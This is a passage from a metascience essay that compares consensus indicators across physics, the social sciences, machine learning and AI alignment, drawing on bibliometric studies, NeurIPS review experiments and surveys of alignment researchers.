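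In *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli named both complexity and a field's level of development as possible causes and said his data could not separate them. Three years later, in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, he and Glänzel called complexity the best explanation available.

They reason that complex systems have many different parts, which interact in non-linear ways and are hard to separate from their surroundings. Such systems need long descriptions and are less predictable. Researchers who can't isolate them have to observe them instead of experimenting, and others are less likely to repeat a study or get the same result. The phenomena are also more varied, so researchers and funding are spread over more topics, and few questions get enough evidence to settle them.

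However, Fanelli and Glänzel acknowledge that complexity need not rise at every step from particles to societies. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a bicycle tyre, but a short equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. Fanelli and Glänzel expect complexity to rise overall, but know of no objective way to rank it within the broad groups of sciences. Without one, it is easy to reason in a circle, calling ecology complex because ecologists disagree and then explaining the disagreement by the complexity.

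They also expect to find soft fields in the physical sciences and see no reason why some social sciences shouldn't have high consensus. This is sensible, but it means a single field can hardly refute them. Neuroscience is still an awkward case, because the brain is one of the most complex objects anyone studies. Yet Fanelli's 2010 regression implies a positive-result rate of 85% for neuroscience and behaviour, the same as for physics and seven percentage points below psychology. This could be because many neuroscientists study single cells and not whole brains. But then complexity is a property of the question rather than the subject, and researchers can choose their questions.

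### How much a theory explains for its cost

Comparisons based on K, from Fanelli's *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, wouldn't have to rely on the names of disciplines. The full formula divides the information explained by the information in the outcome plus what the explanation needs:

K = n[H(Y) − H(Y|X, τ)] / [nH(Y) + mH(X) + L(τ)]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the input data, and τ is the theory and method, whose description is L(τ) bits long. The theory covers n outcomes and uses m inputs. H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer, and H(Y|X, τ) is the uncertainty that remains after using the theory. K is close to 1 when a theory removes nearly all the uncertainty with little input data and a short description, and 0 when it explains nothing.

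One of Fanelli's examples is the solar eclipse of August 2017. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so picking out one square kilometre takes about 28.9 bits. Astronomers predicted the eclipse's position to within about 4 square kilometres, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The prediction therefore accounts for 26.9 of the 28.9 bits, which gives a K of about 0.93. For an eclipse in the year 3000, the expected error is about 815 km in either direction, and K falls to 0.33.

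These figures leave out the size in bits of the theory and data, which is negligible per prediction if astronomers reuse them for many predictions. Fanelli puts the input data at 6,910 bits or more. If astronomers used the data for only one eclipse, K would be 26.9/(28.9 + 6,910), or about 0.004. If they used it for 1,000 eclipses, K would be about 0.75. K is therefore higher for theories that apply to many cases, which is close to what Comte meant by generality.

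An example from animal behaviour suggests that K, too, depends on the question. One theory predicts how dominant and subordinate animals in a group share reproduction. When biologists compared groups within a population, the theory clearly succeeded in only one of 21 species, so Fanelli puts the explained share of the information at about 0.05. When they compared whole populations, the animals were no simpler, but the theory was compatible with almost every species, which would put the share close to 1.

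Fanelli thinks that, for now, K can at best rank fairly similar fields, because widely different systems may not share a scale. Even a reliable K for whole fields wouldn't show that complexity causes disagreement, because complexity and disagreement both lower K. A complex subject requires more input and leaves more uncertainty, and disagreement about methods makes the description of a field's methods longer.

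### Academic tribes

The cultural explanation is often called "academic tribes", a phrase associated with Tony Becher, a British researcher on higher education. For a study he began in 1980, he interviewed 221 academics from 12 subject areas at British and American universities. Inside Higher Ed describes such tribes as groups with norms and values that their members develop and internalise over time. On this view, a doctoral student in sociology learns to write long papers and cite the classics by picking up the group's norms.

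Becher's own position was closer to Fanelli's than the phrase suggests. In *Academic Tribes and Territories* (1989), he argued that the structure of a discipline's knowledge strongly shapes how its members behave, at least in research.

Fanelli and Glänzel accept that culture affects everything they measured, but think a field's subject matter limits that effect. Many disciplines suffer from "physics envy", the wish for the accuracy and prestige of the physical sciences. If research habits were arbitrary and spread by imitation, they argue, most fields would by now look superficially like astrophysics.

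This reply depends on people imitating the most prestigious discipline. A young sociologist needs a job in a sociology department and the approval of sociology referees, so she has more reason to imitate successful sociologists than astrophysicists. Imitation would then preserve the differences between disciplines. Some features of astrophysics are also hard to copy. A historian can write a shorter paper, but would need money to employ 200 co-authors.

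Economists borrowed heavily from mathematics and physics, so their field partly tests whether imitating harder fields changes the indicators. Their vocabulary became more stable than that of biology, but their papers grew much longer. Imitation can apparently change some indicators and not others, though we can't tell whether the subject or economists' own customs explain the ones it didn't change.

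Fanelli and Glänzel also argue that patterns of shared references emerge from thousands of papers, so no individual controls them. That rules out deliberate imitation, but the patterns could still come from a field's culture, since the grammar of a language is also cultural and no individual controls it.

Their result for pronouns is more useful. Pronoun use showed the sharpest split between natural and social sciences, and it probably depends more on style than anything else they measured. They predict that other stylistic features will show the same split. If so, a gradual change across disciplines might suggest that the subject is responsible, but one stylistic feature is weak evidence. Following researchers who change fields would be a better test. If physicists who start to study social networks still write short papers with recent references, even in sociology journals, their training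 is the likely cause.

### Instruments, money and authority

In 1994 Randall Collins proposed that high consensus comes from research technology. He thought rapid discovery and high consensus began in the seventeenth century. Europeans had done empirical research long before then, so he concluded that observation alone couldn't explain the change. He attributed it to researchers continually modifying their equipment, with each new version producing new phenomena. In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers attached spectroscopes to telescopes and could then study what stars are made of.

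Evans and colleagues compare Kuhn, who thought that consensus makes rapid discovery possible, with Collins, who thought that consensus and rapid discovery encourage each other. When equipment keeps producing discoveries, researchers gain more prestige from making new ones than from disputing earlier results. They may therefore stop arguing about an old result even if they aren't convinced it is right.

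Collins thought the social sciences lacked equipment that reliably produces new phenomena. A better survey, for instance, usually gives a more precise answer to a question sociologists were already asking. He did not think the social sciences were short of data or scientific method, or that ideology was their main problem. Unless they invented such equipment, he thought they would probably never have much consensus or rapid discovery. He saw possible exceptions in microsociology, the study of face-to-face interaction, and in artificial intelligence.

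The vocabulary data only partly support him, because turnover was slower in psychology, which has laboratories, than in sociology. Sample size may explain the difference.

Where research depends on expensive instruments, money and authority also help explain consensus. In experimental high-energy physics, much of the agreement forms before there are any results. Once physicists have chosen the technology and the groups that will take part, the rest of the field can hardly ignore the outcome. Fanelli and Glänzel count the size of research teams as a sign of consensus, but note that it may also reflect funding.

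### Fields that hardened and fields that did not

Geneticists settled the foundations of their field quickly. After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, they divided into Mendelians, who thought that heredity works through discrete factors, and biometricians, who studied continuous variation statistically. In the 1910s, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group bred fruit flies to map genes on chromosomes. In 1918, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors acting together could produce continuous variation. Most of the dispute was over by the 1920s. If we date economics from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), it is more than a century older than genetics, so age can't explain why geneticists settled their foundations so early.

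Heredity was no simpler in 1920 than in 1900, but geneticists may have succeeded by starting with a simple part of it. They first studied traits that depend on one or a few genes, in flies that produce a new generation in about two weeks. Collins's explanation fits at least as well, because laboratories could exchange and modify stocks of mutant flies like any other research technology.

Geology changed later in its history, when it was well over a hundred years old. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. In the 1960s, magnetic surveys of the sea floor and better earthquake records persuaded most of them, within about a decade, that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Gradual maturing doesn't explain such a fast change well, and neither does complexity, because the Earth was the same throughout. New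 instruments explain it better, and the US military paid for many of them.

It is less clear that consensus rose. Many geologists had agreed before the 1960s that continents don't move, so the main changes were to what they agreed on and how many findings one theory could connect. Rejection rates would not have shown these changes. In 1967, while geologists were still arguing about drift, the geology journals in Zuckerman and Merton's survey rejected a slightly smaller share of submissions than the physics journals did.

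The social sciences seem to have moved the other way. *Social sciences as learning systems* (Smelser, 2001) describes how social scientists divided their knowledge into ever smaller subfields and research traditions. They still sometimes appeal to general principles such as supply and demand, but overall their work has qualified those principles and fragmented what they know. Specialisation doesn't prove disagreement, since physicists specialise too. But if general principles apply to less and less as research accumulates, the social sciences are becoming less codified with age, which is the opposite of what the maturity explanation predicts. Its defenders can reply that these fields need more time, but that reply is testable only if they say in advance how much.

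### Why a single date is not enough

A sample from a single date, like Fanelli and Glänzel's, can show that old sciences with simple subjects have more consensus than young ones with complex subjects, but not which difference matters. Suppose three invented fields have consensus scores of 70, 50 and 30. The scores fit three formulas equally well:

- Age alone: 10 + 0.2 × age
- Complexity alone: 90 − 20 × complexity
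- Both: 50 + 0.1 × age − 10 × complexity

| Field | Age | Complexity | Score now | In 100 years: age alone | In 100 years: complexity alone | In 100 years: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

A field's age and the complexity of its subject aren't perfectly correlated, so young physical sciences and old social sciences could help separate their effects on the indicators. But researchers would first have to decide when each field began. Astronomy, for example, could date from Babylonian records or from the telescope.

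Repeated measurements are better, but all fields age together, so if every score rises, the cause could be age or a change in publishing that affects every field. Such changes can be large. In the series that Evans and colleagues built from abstracts, the average biology paper contributed about 40 words in 1991–93 and 147 in 2009–11, probably because the database came to include more or longer abstracts.

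A workable study would follow pairs of young and old fields with similar subjects. Research on planets around other stars, for example, is only a few decades old, while research on stars is much older. Behavioural economics and the study of taxation might be a pair in the social sciences. Suppose the young field in each pair gains 20 points on a hardness indicator over 30 years and the old one gains 5. If age matters little once a field is old, the old field's 5 points estimate the effect of changes in publishing, and the young field's extra 15 are evidence that the indicator measures maturity. If the young fields gain no more than the old ones, and the physical pair still scores higher than the social pair, maturity seems unimportant and complexity is the more likely explanation.

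To test complexity properly, researchers would need judges to rate the complexity of individual research questions, for instance by the number of interacting causes, without knowing which field each question came from. They would also need to record when new instruments arrived and when funding changed. If consensus rose soon after these dates in both young and old fields, that would support Collins.

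Researchers who track fields over time should choose the fields at the start of the period, not at the end. Fields that never settle anything may dissolve or merge with others, so a sample of surviving fields could make it look as if fields harden with age even if none of them had changed.

### Agreement on an error

Whichever explanation is right, a field's consensus doesn't show that its conclusions are true. Fanelli and Glänzel suggest that errors are discovered faster in hard fields. Their examples are the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, whose duplicated graphs were discovered in less than a year, and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had a successful career for 20 years with fabricated results. But two frauds are too few to compare fields, and an honest mistake that everyone shares may be harder to find than fraud.

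Practitioners can also share a method that doesn't work. Fanelli's 2019 paper describes a test that astrologers helped design, in which they matched each birth chart to one of three personality profiles. They expected to be right at least half the time but did no better than chance. After Fanelli's correction for bias, K for astrology is below −16.

In established sciences, theory can influence what researchers find. Fanelli (2010) recounts that estimates of how strongly animals inherit sexually selected traits, such as showy plumage, were low for many years, then rose suddenly when new mathematical models predicted high values. The animals are unlikely to have changed, so biologists in at least one of the two periods were probably finding what they expected.

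The number of human chromosomes is a clearer case. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48, and biologists accepted this figure for more than 30 years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, using better methods for spreading chromosomes apart under the microscope, counted 46. They mentioned that colleagues studying human liver cells had already counted 46 repeatedly, but had suspended the work because they couldn't find all 48. Other laboratories soon confirmed the new number. Biologists agreed about as firmly on 48 in 1950 as they did on 46 in 1960, so a perfect measure of consensus would have given nearly the same result in both years.

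## How machine learning distorts the indicators

Indicators of consensus can also change when researchers' beliefs do not. In machine learning, for example, the literature grows very fast, and researchers publish mainly at conferences and cite a lot of software and data. The age of its references makes the field look harder than high-energy physics, but its rejection rates make it look like a social science.

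### Growth and the age of references

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints on a server called arXiv. Contaldi (2026) estimated how fast the number of papers there grew in each field between January 2022 and November 2025. An AI model did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction, but the growth rates come from simple counts that anyone can repeat.

If the number of papers grew at a steady rate r and authors cited them at random, the average reference would be 1/r years old, and r would also set the baseline for Price's index. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) measured the actual ages of references in about 300,000 preprints. NLP is natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

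| Field | Growth per year | Expected Price's index | Expected average age | Measured average age, 2022 | Measured median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 44.1% | 84% | 2.3 years | 6.2 years | 3 years |
| Machine learning | 17.7% | 56% | 5.6 years | 7.6 years | 4 years |
| High-energy physics | 4.4% | 19% | 23 years | 13.7 years | 8 years |

Physics looks harder than machine learning when citation ages are compared with the baseline, although the raw ages make machine learning look much harder. Physicists cite more recent work than random citing would produce, while NLP and machine learning researchers cite older work than it would. The physics row is approximate, because the growth rate also covers gravitation and nuclear physics and the citation ages come from one branch of high-energy physics. But even if physicists chose at random from a constant output since arXiv opened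 in 1991, the average age would be about 15 years, which is above the measured figure.

The growth rates in the table also cover a period slightly too late for references made in 2022. Using Nguyen and Eger's yearly counts from 2013 to 2022 gives an expected average age of about two years for both NLP and machine learning, which strengthens the result. The rapid growth is not new. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found that AI preprints increased roughly tenfold every six years between 1993 and 2019, or 47% a year.

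However, the answer depends on which papers we count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a much broader database, found that AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. This growth of only 8.8% a year predicts an average age of about 11 years. On this count, machine learning authors do prefer recent work. Preprint counts exaggerate growth because some researchers were already publishing before they began posting their papers on arXiv. The broader count includes many applied papers that an author at a leading conference would not cite.

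Growth of about 13% a year would explain the average age of references in machine learning, and 15% to 19% would explain the median. Submissions to the main NLP conference rose fivefold between 2013 and 2022, or about 20% a year. So growth alone probably explains most of the recency of references in these fields, and there is little sign of an excess attributable to consensus. This doesn't mean that authors cite at random. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, repeats Egghe and Rousseau's point that growth influences the ageing of a literature but doesn't cause it.

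### The dispute over "citation amnesia"

Nguyen and Eger also attribute the recency of references to fast-moving research. Average reference ages in four AI categories fell by 43% between 2013 and 2022, while those in other parts of computer science hardly changed. Part of this fall seems to come from an error in the dates. The average for the category called "artificial intelligence" was 17.6 years in 2013 and 12.2 in 2014. In 2013 arXiv received decades of past proceedings from a conference on uncertainty in AI, so old papers with old references were probably counted as new. Without that category, the average fall is 37%.

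In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) compared 20 fields and found that many had begun to cite old work less, with the sharpest declines in NLP and machine learning. They disagree that growth in the number of papers is the cause, because the decline remained when they divided the average reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers.

This correction can't settle the question. If a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and its average reference age stays at 8 years, the corrected figure falls from 8/6.9 = 1.16 to 8/9.2 = 0.87, so the correction creates a decline where there was none. It also uses the number of papers, although the baseline depends on the growth rate.

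Reference ages also depend heavily on the data used. Wahle and colleagues put the average at 9.4 years for NLP and 10.8 for physics, but *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 6.0 years for NLP, using about 71,500 papers from the field's own archive. The two NLP figures differ by more than NLP and physics do in Wahle's data, so it would be unsafe to compare fields using figures from different studies.

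Longer reference lists explain some of the change too. *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers* (Bollmann and Elliott, 2020) found that the average age of references at the main NLP venues fell from 7.7 years in 2013 to 5.5 in 2019. But the number of references per paper to work at least 15 years old stayed about the same. Authors had mostly added references to papers from the last three years. Singh and colleagues found that the share of references to work at least ten years old fell from about 30% to 17.5% between 2014 and 2021, while reference lists grew by 42%. A list of 20 references with 6 old ones would have become a list of 28 with 5 old ones, so the number of old references also fell, but by less than their share.

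Reference lists have also grown at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, report an average of 11 references per paper in 1987, 61 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. During this period, some NLP conferences stopped counting references towards the page limit, so a conference can raise its Price's index by changing a formatting rule.

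Recent papers in some specialties cite even newer work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared 2025 papers on three ways of scoring AI output. The average reference was 3.6 years old in papers on reward models, which supply the scores used in training, and 5.0 years old in papers on evaluation metrics. The paper treats the difference as evidence that reward-model researchers overlook useful older work. Price would have seen the same figures as a sign of a strong research front, and the ages alone can't show which interpretation is right.

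### Citing a tool

Machine learning researchers often cite papers for tools or methods they used. Bollmann and Elliott looked at the works at least 15 years old that NLP papers cited in 2019. The most cited was the paper on BLEU, a program that scores a translation by comparing it with human ones, followed by the papers on a similar program for summaries and a type of neural network. Citations to old papers had also stayed stable in number since 2013 but were going to fewer works. This would raise citation concentration and so count as a sign of consensus.

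Researchers can use a tool without accepting any theory of why it works. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training. They thought it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found evidence against this explanation and proposed another. Researchers could use the method and cite the 2015 paper whichever explanation they accepted.

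Citing the same tools also raises bibliographic coupling. If a paper on translation and a paper on recognising tumours each have 50 references and share five, all to tools, their coupling strength is 5/√(50 × 50) = 0.10, even if they have no research question in common. Other fields cite tools too, and one of the most cited papers in science describes a way to measure protein. A fair comparison would remove citations to tools from every field, which means judging the purpose of each citation. Even then, the size of machine learning would tend to concentrate its citations on a few famous papers.

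Researchers name their new tools, which affects the vocabulary measures. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS papers appeared fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. A constant supply of new names would increase vocabulary turnover, which would look like rapid discovery. It would also lower Evans and colleagues' consensus score, because few of the names become common.

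### Conferences and preprints in databases

Most of the classic indicators are calculated from journal articles, and a sample of journal articles misrepresents machine learning. Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 shows about 124,000 AI publications in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 63,000 in repositories such as arXiv. A database of journals would miss about half of these publications, including most of the field's best-known work.

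Measuring only journal articles would make machine learning look softer, because older references are treated as a sign of a softer field. Singh and colleagues found an average reference age of 7.2 years in NLP journals and 5.9 at conferences. Part of the gap probably comes from publication delay, since a journal article often appears 6 to 18 months after submission and its references age in the meantime. Physicists who publish in journals have the same delay, so comparing them with computer scientists who publish at conferences exaggerates the difference between the fields.

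A database can also distort the index by failing to recognise references. Suppose a paper has 50 references, 30 of them recent, and the database can't match 20 of the recent ones because they are preprints or conference papers. The measured index is then 10/30, or 33%, instead of the true 60%. Nguyen and Eger checked a sample of their own data by hand and found both missing and wrongly assigned references.

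Preprints also distort citation counts, because the same paper may exist on arXiv, in conference proceedings and in a journal. If 60 papers cite the preprint and 40 cite the conference version, a database that doesn't merge them will list two moderately cited papers instead of one highly cited paper. This makes citations look less concentrated, which is the opposite of the effect that tools have.

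Since late 2025, growth has affected comparisons with other fields too. Contaldi found that the number of mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. He links the increase to AI models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, though his only evidence is the timing and the pattern across fields. If a literature that had been growing by 7% a year doubled its output for one year, the baseline for Price's index would rise from about 29% to 33%. Single-author papers also increased by about 70% in a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. Fanelli and Glänzel treat small teams as a sign of low consensus, so by that indicator both fields would seem to be getting softer.

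### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has produced some of the best evidence on reviewer agreement in any field. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same random tenth of the submissions. After withdrawals, 166 papers had decisions from both committees.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
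| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that accepted papers at the same rates but chose them at random would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, compared with about 35% expected by chance, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if different committees had reviewed them. Cohen's kappa was about a third both times, so the rise in submissions from 1,678 to more than 9,000 had no clear effect on agreement.

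If the committees' judgements follow a normal distribution, the NeurIPS decisions imply a correlation of about .55 between committees, compared with .60 to .66 for the grant reviews that Cole studied. On this rough comparison, machine learning shows no sign of unusually high consensus about new work. The procedures differed, however, since NeurIPS reviewers could read each other's reports and discuss them before deciding.

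When Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers, they found that reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones. Selection may explain some of the difference, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation.

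Stricter selection would make the outcome depend more on luck. With a correlation of .55, a conference that accepted only 10% of submissions would replace nearly two-thirds of its accepted papers if it repeated the review.

In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%. A rejection rate of about 75% would have put it between psychology and sociology in Zuckerman and Merton's survey. The acceptance rate was also about 25% in 2014, when NeurIPS received a thirteenth as many submissions. Hargens thought that such stability in journals reflected consensus, but at NeurIPS it at least partly reflects custom, because in 2014 the organisers gave both committees a target acceptance rate of 22.5%.

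### Reviews and references from language models

Reviewer agreement will be harder to interpret if language models write the reviews. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews at a major machine learning conference in late 2025. Two reviews from the same model may agree because they share its tendencies.

If models wrote 21% of reviews, the effect on average agreement would still be small. If reviewers decided independently whether to use a model, both reviews in a random pair would be model-written only 4.4% of the time (0.21²). If models wrote 80% of reviews, that figure would be 64%, and a high kappa might mostly reflect how consistent a model's reviews are. The 21% estimate depends on detection software, which can mistake human writing for a machine's.

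Language models also invent references. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. At about 55 references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 2,700. So few would hardly change Price's index for a field, though the company may have missed some. Models may also recommend real papers that are already famous, which would concentrate citations in a way that checking for false references can't detect.

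### Benchmarks and reported gains

A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed set of test data and a rule for scoring the results. Many machine learning papers propose a method and report that it scores higher on a benchmark than earlier methods. Reviewers often expect such a gain, so a method without one is harder to publish. This should produce a very high positive-result rate, which would count as a sign of a soft field on Fanelli's indicator. His search phrase would also miss most of these papers, because the words "test the hypothesis" rarely appear in them.

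Competition can produce apparent gains even when no method is better. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants that are as good as the existing method, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 20 will on average score about 0.9 points higher than the existing method. If the researcher reports only that variant, the result will look like progress.

Mario Lucic and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in 2018 with generative adversarial networks, a type of model that produces images. When they gave improved versions proposed by different teams the same opportunity for tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. The language of papers may also have become more promotional. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that words stressing qualities such as novelty and importance became about 50% more common in NeurIPS abstracts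 between 2015 and 2024.

### Is a shared benchmark a form of consensus?

There is a good case that machine learning is a high-consensus field. A benchmark is much like one of Kuhn's model achievements, because it shows researchers which problems to tackle and what counts as a solution. Anyone with the code and data can check a claimed score, often within days, and rivals who disagree about much else can accept the result. Shared code and data also resemble the research technology that Collins described.

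Some of this agreement also holds on new test data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, so the ranking produced by years of competition was not just luck on one set of photographs.

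But researchers can agree on a score without agreeing on what it measures. NLP researchers used BLEU for years while many of them criticised it as a poor guide to translation quality. They may have kept using it because referees expected a figure they could compare with earlier papers. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* notes about those in its own area, so agreement on one may last only a few years. And a higher score doesn't explain why a method works, as the dispute over batch normalisation shows.

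Shared benchmarks are best seen as real agreement on methods, like economists' agreement on how to identify a causal effect. They also produce agreement on a narrow class of findings, namely which system does better on a given test, but much less agreement on the questions the tests are supposed to inform. In a 2022 survey of 480 NLP researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a language model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Only 17% thought that larger models and more data could solve practically any important problem in NLP, though respondents had guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would.

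## Where the indicators could place AI alignment

AI alignment has the same rapid growth and conference culture as the rest of machine learning. It is also hard to measure because researchers don't agree on which documents belong to it. Most maps of the literature cover AI safety, a broader field that usually includes topics such as robustness to noisy data. According to *How we define AI safety tools*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, AI safety has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted boundary. The Observatory, a research-data project, therefore had to write its own definition.

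### Which documents count

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) is an early map of the field. Its sources included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, and 707 papers from arXiv. The forum posts leaned towards theory and the arXiv papers towards applied work. Leaving out the forum would remove three-quarters of these documents and much of the theory. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a small 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the forum their main outlet.

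Citation databases generally miss forum posts and company blogs, even when conventional papers cite them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, cites at least seven blog posts from 2022 or later, four of them on Anthropic's alignment blog. A database that couldn't match these posts would underestimate Price's index.

Maps based on published papers describe a different field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. Of eight types of risk, the most common was noise and outliers in data, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the question of whether an AI system would let people correct it. That question is central to alignment, so this corpus may reflect reliable engineering more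 than alignment.

ETO's counts are much larger. *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a deliberately broad definition and estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. *The state of global AI safety research*, which reports an earlier ETO count, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters. ETO's *AI safety*, which has newer figures, credits American authors with 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

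*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on safety. The largest topics were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, had 27. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, had nine.

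Alignment would look like a branch of machine learning if the indicators were calculated from conference papers, but it might look closer to philosophy if they were calculated from forum posts. Including company reports would change the result again, because laboratories publish some of their work only on their own websites.

### What researchers answered

Several surveys have asked alignment or AI-risk researchers about disputed propositions. None used a random sample of the field.

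*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Nearly all of them responded to a post on LessWrong, so there is no response rate. Respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem. They were most optimistic about interpretability and about evaluations of what models can do, and least optimistic about theoretical work.

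The survey also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. They predicted the ranking of research directions well, but they wrongly expected their colleagues to say that work on alignment is incompatible with work on AI capabilities and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within five years. A survey that measured only perceived consensus would have been misleading on both questions.

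For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most respondents were academic AI researchers, and only about 9% worked on safety. Safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average reported for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through one fellowship programme, so the survey provides very little evidence about agreement within alignment.

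*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk who agreed to share them. It gives no response rate. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%. Some of this spread comes from respondents' different ideas of what counts as disempowerment. One commenter thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, so the true spread could be wider.

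Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, ran polls in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares a panel of 14 researchers with the wider community, which cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. Neither group has a response rate. About five of the panellists seem to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, according to one commenter, so the panel doesn't represent alignment well.

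The surveys used different scales, so to compare them we can divide each standard deviation by what it would be if the answers were spread evenly over all the options. For k options spaced one point apart, that value is √[(k² − 1)/12]. The ratio is 0 if all respondents give the same answer, 1 if their answers are spread evenly, and above 1 if they split equally between the two ends of the scale.

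| Survey | Proposition | Standard deviation | If answers were evenly spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | We can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.32 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| Field | Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 1.03 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Safety leaders | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 24.2 points | 29.2 points | 0.83 |
| CaML panel | Deceptive AIs will hide from interpretability tools | 2.6 | 3.16 | 0.82 |
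| CaML panel | Preventing extreme suffering matters more at the margin than preventing existential catastrophe | 3.2 | 3.16 | 1.01 |

On the Chicago panel of economists, an average of about 69% took the majority side, 25% were uncertain and 6% were opposed, which gives a ratio of about 0.73 on a three-point scale. The alignment ratios are mostly higher, but CaML chose controversial statements and Field chose common objections to AI safety, while the Chicago panel answered a broader mixture. The alignment surveys show that researchers disagree about some important questions, but not that they disagree more than economists do.

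Interviews suggest the same. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

### The fields side by side

Most of the indicators have never been calculated for alignment. In the table, "inferred" means the entry comes from a related field or from known features of alignment.

| Indicator | Physics | Psychology | Economics | AI alignment |
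|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' map of disciplines | Hard | Soft | Soft | Unknown |
| Price's index | 60–70% | About 42% (all social sciences) | About 42% (all social sciences) | Inferred: high in conference papers, largely because of growth |
| Shared references | More unequally distributed than in psychology | Less coherent than in economics | More coherent than in psychology | Unknown |
| Settled core | Large, with stable textbooks | Probably smaller | Strong common training | Inferred: small |
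| Rejection rate | 24% (1967) | 51–70% (1967) | 69% (1967) | Inferred: 70–80% at large conferences |
| Reviewer agreement | .32 (grants) | .19 (one journal) | .37 (grants) | Inferred: about .33, as for all NeurIPS papers |
| Positive results | 85% | 92% | 92% | Unknown |
| Replication rate | No comparable figure | 49% | 42.5% | Unknown |
| Graph area | Larger, as in other natural sciences | Smaller, as in other social sciences | Smaller, as in other social sciences | Unknown |
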